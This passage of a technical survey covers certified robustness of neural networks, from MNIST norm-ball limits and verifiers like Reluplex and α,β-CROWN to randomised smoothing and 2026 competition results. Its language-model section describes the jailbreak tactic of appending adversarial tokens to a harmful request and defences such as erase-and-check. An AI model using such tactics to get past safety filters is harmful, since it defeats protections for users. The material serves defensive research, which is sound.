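One model tested on these images had a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered at that radius, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on only 63%. On the hand-made images, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof was correct but rested on the false assumption that the label never changes within 0.4. Since 0.4 is also more than half of the 0.737 gap that Yang and colleagues measured, no classifier can be robust at 0.4 around every MNIST training image.

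Training for robustness made the problem worse. On the program's successful changes at radius 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the people 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist l-infinity attacks of that size never agreed with them. Jacobsen (2019) had reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robust classifiers are more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but models trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

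For photographs, the radii in common use are smaller and the danger is less immediate. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which l-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. That is just below 27/255, which is half the measured gap, but about three times the usual radius of 8/255. In ImageNet, a change of 16/255 can be enough to make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

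Small objects are a particular problem for l2. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 10 by 10 pixels of a 224 by 224 colour image. If the pedestrian differs from the background by 0.3 in each colour value, painting them out is an l2 change of 0.3 × √300 ≈ 5.2. Adding or subtracting 0.013 from every colour value in the image has the same l2 size and is almost invisible. A detector certified against every change of that size would have to give the same output with and without the pedestrian.

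A better distance measure would help, but we can't expect to find a perfect one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always ranks same-label pictures closer than different-label ones is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone with such a distance could classify perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled example. In practice, someone has to check that people still give altered images near the proposed radius their original label.

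### Rotation, fog and a moving camera

Another objection to norm balls is that they leave out most of the changes that real images undergo. Even shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel turns some black pixels white, which is an l-infinity change close to 1. An l-infinity ball large enough to include that shift would include nearly every possible picture. Fog and glare also change images by a large amount, but in regular ways.

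Another option is to describe the change by its physical parameters and certify a range of those. For rotation, the claim is then that the model labels the rotated image correctly at every angle between −30° and 30°. These images may be far apart in pixel distance, but the set has only one dimension because only the angle varies.

In 2019, Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented DeepG, a system that proves such claims. The value of each pixel in the rotated image depends on the angle, usually along a curve. DeepG encloses this curve between two straight lines in three steps:

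1. It computes the pixel's value at a sample of angles and fits a line that lies below all of the sampled values.
2. It bounds how far the curve could fall below that line at the angles it did not sample.
3. It lowers the line by that amount, so that the line is below the curve at every angle.

In the paper's example, the fitted lower line for one pixel is 1.07 − 0.9 × angle (in radians). The largest violation is 0.08 and the search has a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.9 × angle. It finds an upper line in the same way and passes the lines for all pixels to an ordinary verifier, which tries to prove that every image between them is classified correctly.

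Balunović and colleagues drew 100 random MNIST test images and discarded those that the network misclassified. DeepG certified 87.8% of the rest for rotations of up to 30° either way. An earlier method, which tracked only each pixel's lowest and highest values at every step of the calculation, certified 7.1%. On CIFAR-10, DeepG also certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images, for rotations of up to 10°. But that network was only 71.2% accurate, so its certified accuracy over all images would be roughly 63%.

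Combinations of changes are harder to certify against. On MNIST, 34.0% of images were certified against combined small changes of scale, angle, contrast and brightness. An attack found no errors on any of the images, so the remaining two-thirds were neither proved robust nor shown to fail.

The same approach extends to other effects that a formula can describe. A simple model of fog mixes each pixel with a light grey, and the share of grey is the parameter. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a more faithful formula needs the distance to everything in the picture. Camera motion is harder still, because moving the camera sideways reveals surfaces that were hidden in the original image, and no formula applied to that image can recover them. A certificate over physical parameters is easier to relate to the conditions of use than one over pixel distances, but it covers only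 the fog or motion that the formula describes.

### Text and language models

The smallest edit to a text changes a whole character or word, whereas an edit to an image can be as small as making one pixel slightly darker. Changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

A word-substitution guarantee covers every sentence that can be made from the original using a list of allowed replacements for each word. A 20-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, versions. If at most three words may change, there are only 147,351, few enough to run the model on all of them. The guarantee depends on the list, though, and whether a synonym is suitable depends on context. For example, "chilly" can replace "cold" in a weather report but not in "the patient has a cold".

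Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. Zhang and Sun give the example of deleting "just" from a spam email, which leaves it spam but may get it past a filter. They count this as a distance of 1, measured in words. Counting characters would give at least 4, so the unit matters here as it does for pixels. A distance of one word also covers deleting "not" from "do not take with alcohol", and a model whose output stays the same after that change is making a mistake. Such edits are easy to find. Tramèr and colleagues mention a study in which people changed the meaning of documents with as few edits as possible.

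Language models convert text into lists of numbers called embeddings, so a verifier can draw an ordinary ball around the embedding of a sentence. Most points in the ball don't correspond to any sentence, and a paraphrase may fall outside it. Even so, this form of text robustness suits existing verifiers best. The 2026 verification competition included safenlp, a 2024 benchmark in which networks far smaller than a chatbot classify sentences from their embeddings.

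People who attack chatbots often leave a harmful request unaltered and append tokens (words or fragments of words) that make the model more likely to comply. Erase-and-check, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues introduced in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), gives a guarantee against this. It uses a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. To protect against up to 20 appended tokens, it runs the filter on the full prompt and on the 20 versions with the last 1, 2, …, 20 tokens removed. If the filter flags any of them as harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

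If an attacker adds 20 tokens or fewer, one of the 21 versions is the original request. If the filter would have flagged that request alone, the system rejects the altered prompt, whatever the added tokens are. The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's ordinary detection rate on harmful requests.

The guarantee does not cover a request that the attacker has reworded, or one that the filter misses even without the extra tokens. It also does not cover harmless prompts, which are rejected if the filter flags any of their 21 versions. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts and its errors were independent, the system would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because the 21 versions are so similar. If the extra tokens may be anywhere in the prompt, the number of versions grows quickly, reaching 166,751 for three extra tokens in a 100-token prompt.

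Erase-and-check concerns a filter with two possible answers. A chatbot can reply with any text, and a harmless change to the prompt will often change the wording of the reply, so requiring the same output makes little sense. A guarantee about replies needs a judge, a rule or second model that classifies them as acceptable or unacceptable. The certificate then applies to the judge's verdict. If the judge classifies some harmful replies as acceptable, the chatbot can produce them without violating the certificate.

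*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) does not require a distance between prompts. The method is for chatbots with a narrow job, such as customer support. A second model, trained only on text about that job, estimates the probability of each reply without using the prompt. The system releases a reply only if the chatbot's probability for it is at most a set multiple of the second model's. Since the prompt cannot influence the second model, no prompt can raise the probability of releasing a given reply above a fixed limit. If the second model gives a reply a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and the multiple is 10¹⁰, the chance of releasing that reply is at most 10⁻²⁰ per attempt.

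This covers every possible prompt, which no certificate based on edit distance can do. But the limit applies to each reply separately, and there are so many unwanted replies that their total probability could still be substantial. Someone also has to decide which replies count as unwanted.

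## Proving robustness around a data point

A proof that a classifier gives the right label throughout a ball usually works with margins. The margin against a wrong class j is the score of the correct class y minus the score of j:

marginⱼ(x′) = score_y(x′) − scoreⱼ(x′)

The classifier is right at x′ if every margin is positive there. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes verification as finding the smallest margin for each wrong class over all x′ in the ball. If all of these minima are positive, the model is robust around the data point.

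A verifier doesn't need to find the exact minimum margin, because a positive lower bound is enough to prove robustness. For example, proving that the minimum is at least 0.3 completes the proof. If the verifier can only prove that it is at least −0.3, the question stays open, because the true minimum may still be positive.

Verification is difficult because the network is nonlinear. In most of the networks that verifiers handle, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum z and then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. If no unit switches between the two inside a ball, the network is a weighted sum of its inputs there and its minimum is easy to calculate, but verification gets hard when many units can switch.

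### A network with two hidden units

The network below has two inputs and one margin. Its hidden units come from an example in *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023).

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

margin = h₁ + h₂ − 1

At the point (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1, so the margin is 1. Within l-infinity distance X of this point, x₁ ranges from 1 − X to 1 + X and x₂ from −X to X.

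If X is below 0.5, both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are at least 1 − 2X, which is positive, so both units stay active. The margin is then (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1, and its smallest value is 1 − 2X. At X = 0.5 the margin reaches zero at the point (0.5, 0), and at slightly larger distances the network gets some points wrong. The true radius is therefore 0.5. Real networks are too big for anyone to find the radius by inspection, and the methods below differ in how much of the 0.5 they can prove and how much computation they need.

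### Constraint solving

The most direct method is to write the network as a list of constraints and use a solver to search for an input in the ball whose margin is zero or less. If no such input exists, the network is robust throughout the ball.

Each ReLU has two cases, either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0, so two units have four combinations. At X = 0.4, z is at least 0.2 for both units, so the three combinations with an inactive unit are impossible. The remaining combination is a linear problem, and its smallest margin is 0.2. At X = 0.6, the solver would find a counterexample such as (0.4, 0), where the margin is −0.2.

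Checking every combination is infeasible for larger networks. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, delays the case splits as long as it can. It first ignores the link between z and h in each unit and solves the remaining linear constraints with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems. It then repairs the units where h does not equal max(0, z), one at a time. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only if it has to keep repairing that unit.

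Mixed-integer programming hands the cases to a general-purpose optimiser instead. Suppose we already know that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. A switch a, which must be 0 or 1, then expresses the ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u × a, h ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

With a = 1, the constraints force h = z, and with a = 0 they force h = 0. Units that can't switch inside the ball don't need an a, so tight bounds l and u make the problem much smaller. The verifier that won the 2026 competition still uses this encoding for smaller networks.

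Reluplex became known for its proofs about ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units, turn five numbers about two aircraft into one of five turn advisories. Most of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerned ranges of flight conditions, not balls around data points. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. ACAS Xu is now a routine test for verification tools. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds per check, and three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47.

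### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is the cheapest method. It starts with a range for each input and works out a range for each unit, layer by layer. For the example network at X = 0.2:

- x₁ is between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₂ is between −0.2 and 0.2.
- x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are both between 0.6 and 1.4, and so are h₁ and h₂.
- The margin is between 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and 1.4 + 1.4 − 1 = 1.8.

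The lower bound is positive, so this proves robustness. For a general radius X, the lower bound is 2 × (1 − 2X) − 1 = 1 − 4X, which is positive only when X is below 0.25, so intervals certify only radii less than half of the true radius.

The other half is lost because the calculation treats the ranges of h₁ and h₂ as independent, when both depend on x₂. h₁ is smallest when x₂ = X and h₂ is smallest when x₂ = −X, but x₂ can't be both. In a deep network this slack builds up with every layer, and the final range is often too wide to be useful.

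### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps each unit's bounds as formulas in the inputs, so terms can cancel. In the example, both units are active for every X below 0.5, so h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂ and h₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂. Adding them cancels x₂, so the lower bound on the margin is 1 − 2X and the method recovers the full radius of 0.5.

For a unit that might switch, no single formula is exact. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the usual pair of lines that enclose the ReLU when z lies between l < 0 and u > 0:

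α × z ≤ h ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

The lower line is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1, and current tools search for the slopes that give the best final bound. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and can be well above it in the middle.

The effect appears if we keep the same hidden units but change the margin to 1.5 − h₁ − h₂ and move to the point (0, 0). Both units can now switch between active and inactive, however small the radius. The true radius is 0.75, but linear bounds certify only radii below 0.5, and interval bounds certify only radii below 0.375.

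### Branch and bound

Branch and bound closes this gap by splitting the problem. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the loop: compute a lower bound on the margin, stop if it is positive, and otherwise pick a ReLU, split the problem into its active and inactive cases, and repeat for each. On the second example, at X = 0.6, it goes like this:

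1. Each unit's z is between −1.2 and 1.2, so the upper line is h ≤ 0.5z + 0.6. The lower bound on the margin is −0.3, which settles nothing.
2. Split on h₁. If it is inactive, the margin is 1.5 − h₂. Since h₂ is at most 1.2, the margin is at least 0.3, and this case is proved.
3. If h₁ is active, it equals x₁ − x₂. The lower bound is still −0.3, so split on h₂ as well.
4. If both are active, the margin is 1.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.3. If only h₁ is active, the margin is 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂), again at least 0.3.

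Every case now has a proof, so the network is robust at this radius. The split helps because fixing a unit as active or inactive removes the gap between the two lines that bound its output.

In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with each unit that can switch, but most branches end long before every such unit is fixed. For five networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs, Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems. They also found that splitting a case almost never made its bound worse, so a verifier can fix several units at once and go back if it fixed more than it needed to. This cut the average running time by 17% to 30%.

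Some tools split the input ranges instead. That works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but much less well for an image with thousands.

### What "unknown" means

A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust point robust, and complete if, given enough time, it can determine whether any given point is robust. Interval and linear bounds on their own are sound but incomplete. Constraint solving and branch and bound are sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic. Rounding errors or bugs in the verifier can still produce a false proof.

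Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given region is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is enough to check it, but every known complete method, which must either find a counterexample or prove that none exists, takes exponentially long in the worst case. If 100 units could each be active or inactive within the region, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations.

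One benchmark in the 2026 competition shows where this difficulty comes from. It translates logic formulas into ReLU networks so that a network has a counterexample exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast at deciding whether such a choice exists, a problem called 3-SAT for which no always-fast method is known. The worst case is a poor guide to typical ones, though, and four tools solved all 100 of the benchmark's formulas, the largest of which had about 100 variables.

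In practice, a complete verifier runs under a time limit. If it hasn't finished by then, the result is as inconclusive as an "unknown" from an incomplete verifier. The point may be robust or it may have a counterexample, though most tools run a quick attack first, which usually finds the easy counterexamples. Certified accuracy counts only the points with a proof, so it depends partly on how much computing time the verifier was given.

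### Lipschitz bounds

If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, it can fall by at most L times the distance the input moves, so it stays positive up to a distance of margin / L. (The version in terms of the two highest scores has an extra √2 in l2 because its L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores.) For the first example network, a change of size X in l-infinity never changes the margin by more than 2X, whichever units are active. So L = 2 and the certified radius is 1 / 2 = 0.5, which is the exact robust radius.

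For a real network, nobody knows the best L, but multiplying the layers' constants is an easy way to get a valid one. In the example, each hidden unit can change by 2X and the output adds two of them, so L = 4 and the radius is 0.25, no better than with intervals. Brau and colleagues note that for an ordinarily trained network, the product is typically so large that the certified radius is tiny.

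The same calculation in l2 gives the exact radius. The first layer of the example and the output each have constant √2, so L = 2 and the radius is 0.5, the true distance to the nearest error. The bound is tight because the first layer rotates its input and stretches every direction by the same factor, √2. A designer who wants tight bounds can therefore build a network from orthogonal matrices, which preserve l2 distances, so that the product of the layers' constants is 1.

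A large margin means very little unless L is known. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but that margin fell to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 around the same image.

Lipschitz certificates also take by far the least computation per input. Once L is known, computing the radius takes a single run of the network, so a deployed system could do it for every input it receives. Without a label for that input, the certificate shows that the answer is stable within that radius, but not that it is correct.

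### Where the tools stood in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, is a good guide to what these methods can do. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran thirteen tools on 3,373 queries about 467 networks in the main track. In a typical query, the tool has to prove that one network is robust around one image, or find a counterexample, before time runs out. Most tools ran on a cloud machine with a single mid-range graphics processor.

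The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months using an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then tries linear bounds without splitting, still settled 46%.

The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

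| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per query | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safenlp) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
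| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% is hard to interpret because the mix of queries is arbitrary. Almost a third of the queries concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without those the winner's share is 91%. But the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks leave out images that a quick method could verify, so the tools would do better on a random sample of images.

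The number of parameters is not a good guide to difficulty either. The winner proved all 18 queries about VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters, but some of those queries let only a single pixel change. It failed on 77 of 200 queries about transformers less than a thousandth of that size, where every pixel could change by 1/255. It settled 99 of 100 queries in another benchmark, which covers camera movements, but those movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. An engineer who reads that a tool "scales" to some network should first check the radius used in the queries.

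Wrong answers are rarer than unsettled ones, but they matter more for safety. A tool lost 150 points for a wrong answer and gained 10 for a right one. Ladner and colleagues report a combined count of wrong answers and cases in which a tool claimed a counterexample but didn't supply a valid one. The count was zero for five of the thirteen tools, including Vibecheck and the third-placed PyRAT. It was one for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed NeuralSAT, and 955 for the unfinished tool Agate, whose developer blames a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

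These counts probably miss some errors, because the right answer to most queries is unknown and the organisers can refute a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. ACT may be better at transformers, or some of its proofs may be false. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. I would not rely on its transformer proofs in a safety argument until a second verifier had confirmed them.

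### Training a network so that it can be verified

A robust network can be almost impossible to verify. De Palma gives the example of adversarial training, in which developers attack the network with altered inputs and teach it to get them right. The resulting networks withstand attacks well, but verifiers can't certify them in a reasonable time.

Certified training puts the verifier's bound into the training loss, so that training increases the provable margin. Oddly, loose interval bounds work better for this than tighter ones, apparently because they vary more smoothly as the weights change. Networks trained on interval bounds alone are easy to verify but have poor ordinary accuracy, so recent methods mix the interval bound with the margin under attack. In the first example network at X = 0.3, the strongest attack reduces the margin to 0.4 and the interval bound is −0.2, so an equal mixture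 trains on a margin of 0.1. Developers adjust the weighting to trade ordinary accuracy against provability.

The cost is still high. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers with a recent mixed method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Four of the six networks were:

| Dataset and l-infinity radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
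|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Ordinary training gives about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a developer who wants certificates at 8/255 from this method has to accept an error rate of 43% instead of 5% on unaltered images. Few real applications could tolerate that. The top model on the RobustBench leaderboard is far more accurate, both on unaltered images and under attacks of the same size, but it has no proof of robustness. Part of the difference comes from its far larger training effort. The 2023 work with diffusion models also achieved somewhat higher certified accuracy at 8/255 than the table shows.

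The first two rows also show how timeouts can obscure a comparison. The standard network looks more robust than the wide one, by 66.04% to 60.28%. But some of the images that timed out may also be robust, so the true share is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one. These ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust.

De Palma tries to improve the tradeoff between ordinary and certified accuracy by training a student network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher network. During this training, the certified loss keeps the student verifiable. He reports significantly better combinations of the two accuracies than with the same training losses alone.

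### Lipschitz networks with a billion parameters

Networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 don't need the search. For years, the objection to them was that they stayed small and did badly on large datasets. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to 2 billion parameters.

The main obstacle was keeping the weight matrices orthogonal. An ordinary training step destroys that property, and earlier methods restored it with heavy computation at every step. LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal, and approximates that rotation with a few matrix multiplications. A correction once per pass through the data removes the accumulated error. Hu and colleagues also had to replace convolutions, which image networks usually use to combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only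 if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing.

On ImageNet, with separate models trained for the two l2 radii, the results were:

| Network | Parameters | l2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
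| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

This is a big improvement at radius 1. At radius 36/255, the gain in certified accuracy is only half a percentage point over a network less than a twentieth of the size, although that network had extra training images. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers get well over 80% right, so the loss in accuracy is still severe.

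The radii are also small for images of this size. In a 224 by 224 colour image, changing every colour value by one 8-bit step gives an l2 change of 1.52, which exceeds the larger radius. The change that caused the panda to be classified as a gibbon has an l2 size of up to about 2.7.

Results are better for small photographs. On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, had 92.7% ordinary accuracy, close to that of an ordinary network. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at radius 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. The extra data was important. Without it, enlarging the model from 64 to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. These certificates don't replace the l-infinity ones, because even the l2 ball of radius 108/255 is slightly too small to contain an l-infinity ball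 of radius 2/255.

This approach doesn't work for standard transformers, the design behind today's language models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so the output can change arbitrarily fast for large enough inputs, and no finite L exists. Researchers have built modified attention layers with a finite L, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The two networks in the 2026 competition's vision-transformer benchmark were small, one with only two layers and the other with three.

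## Statistical guarantees from random sampling

Random sampling only requires running the model, so it also works on networks that are too large for a verifier or have no finite Lipschitz constant. It can support two different claims. Randomised smoothing averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input and gives, with high confidence, a radius within which no perturbation changes the averaged model's answer. Probabilistic robustness bounds how often random perturbations make the original model fail, so rare inputs within the tested distance may still cause failures.

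### The radius of a smoothed classifier

Take any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g gives x whichever class f is most likely to give to x plus random noise, where the noise in each number is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer everywhere within an l2 distance of

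R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a lower bound, above 0.5, on the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of x to the top class. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because a standard normal variable has a 90% chance of being below 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is therefore about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that is consistent with p:

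1. Suppose f gives class A to 90% of the noisy copies of x. An attacker who moves x by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d.
2. We don't know where f's other answers lie, so we assume the arrangement that helps the attacker most. Cohen and colleagues show that this is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, with every point beyond it in another class. Since 10% of the cloud is beyond the boundary, it must be 1.28σ = 0.64 from x.
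3. After the move, the boundary is only 0.64 − d away, and class A's share of the cloud is Φ(1.28 − d/σ). At d = 0.3 the share is 75%, and at d = 0.64 it reaches 50%, where class A can lose the vote.

Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because f might have this flat boundary. If we also have an upper bound q on the probability of the runner-up class, the radius becomes σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is larger when several other classes share the remaining probability.

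For a neural network, p has to be estimated by sampling. Suppose f gives the same class to all 100,000 noisy copies, and we accept a 0.001 chance of a false certificate. The lower bound on p is then 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at this error rate, and a million samples would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ.

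A larger σ raises the limit too, but f then has to recognise much noisier images. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet, using the best σ they found for each radius:

| l2 radius | σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

At radius 1, this 2019 method does much better than the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt on both measures. The noise it adds is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.25 has an l2 norm of about 97, almost 200 times the certified radius of 0.5.

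Hu and colleagues, who developed LipNeXt, object that smoothing can certify a point that is not robust. They put the rate of such errors below 0.1% but consider even that too high for security-critical uses, and they say that lowering it takes many more noisy images. They overstate the increase, because the number of images needed grows only logarithmically as the error rate falls. If the model gives every noisy image the same label, going from one error in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius takes twice as many images.

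### Running a smoothed model

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the original network f. The original network may have an adversarial example within 0.01 of an image for which g has a certified radius of 0.64, so a developer who certifies g and then ships f has no guarantee. Shipping g means running f on many noisy copies of every input.

Hu and colleagues report that certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of model runs, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a figure of tens or hundreds of thousands. At 100,000 runs per image, a dataset of 1,000 images requires 100 million runs, which is feasible as a one-off job. At the same rate, certifying every image from a camera that takes 30 a second would require 3 million runs a second. *RRISE* (2026) describes smoothing as difficult to deploy where response time matters.

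A deployed system could skip the certificate and take a vote among, say, 100 noisy copies of the input. This is usually enough for a clean image, but the theorem is about the true probabilities, which a small sample only estimates. In the example above, a perturbation of size 0.6 can reduce the correct class's probability to 53%. With two classes, a vote among 100 copies would then be wrong about a quarter of the time, even though the perturbation is inside the certified radius. The system should therefore decline to answer when the vote is close.

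Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the computation that certification requires. *RRISE* describes methods that use fewer samples on easy inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that relatively few samples can give useful certificates. This fits the formula, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ for 1,000 copies that all receive the same label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitute certificates that take less computation. They have a marginal guarantee, which limits how often they are wrong across inputs but does not give each input its own guarantee.

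### How often random noise causes an error

A model is probabilistically robust at x if

P(f(x + noise) = y(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

for a stated noise distribution and a small failure rate ε. Anderson and Sojoudi (2021), in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, prefer this to a worst-case guarantee for random noise, because the latter can reject a model over inputs that almost never occur, but they do not recommend it for attacks.

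Suppose a camera adds independent noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each pixel of an MNIST image, and the nearest errors lie beyond a flat boundary at an l2 distance of 0.06 from the original image. The noisy image crosses the boundary only if the noise toward the boundary exceeds six standard deviations, which happens about once in a billion images. But an attacker can cross it with a change of just over 0.06, about a fifth of the typical l2 norm of the noise.

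The most direct way to bound the failure rate is to count failures among independent samples. If the true rate is ε, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This chance falls to 1% when n is roughly 4.6/ε, so that many samples without a failure give 99% confidence that the rate is below ε.

Hoeffding's inequality is more general. It bounds how far the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can be from its true mean, but it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. It needs ln(100)/(2ε²) samples to get within ε at the same confidence.

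| Failure rate to rule out | Samples with no failures | Samples for a Hoeffding bound of that width |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 23,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 230 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row matters because aviation guidance uses 10⁻⁹ per hour as the limit for the most serious failures. At 10,000 images a second, testing 4.6 billion samples takes a little over five days, while testing the number required by the Hoeffding bound would take about seven million years. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that authorities base approvals on statistical tests. It suggests using Hoeffding's inequality to work out the sample size for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but doesn't give the number.

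If every sample is a noisy copy of one image, even five days of sampling establishes the rate only for that image. Bounding the rate over all the images a system will meet requires drawing a new image, as well as new noise, for each sample. Adding noise 460,000 times to each of 10,000 images produces 4.6 billion samples, but they are not independent.

### RoMA

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) tries to avoid these sample sizes by assuming a shape for the distribution of the model's scores. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, intend it for accidental perturbations, such as those from a scratched lens, and not for attacks. For one image, it works as follows:

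1. Generate perturbed copies of the image, typically 1,000, within a given l-infinity radius.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any class other than its original answer.
3. Use the Anderson–Darling test, a standard check, to see whether these scores look normally distributed.
4. If they don't, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score s with (s^λ − 1)/λ for a suitable λ, and test again. If the scores fail again, stop without a result.
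5. Fit a normal curve and calculate the probability that a new copy's score would exceed a threshold, such as 60%.

The threshold excludes low-confidence errors, as in the confidence-based version of global robustness. For one image, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, so the threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean and the robustness score is about 96%.

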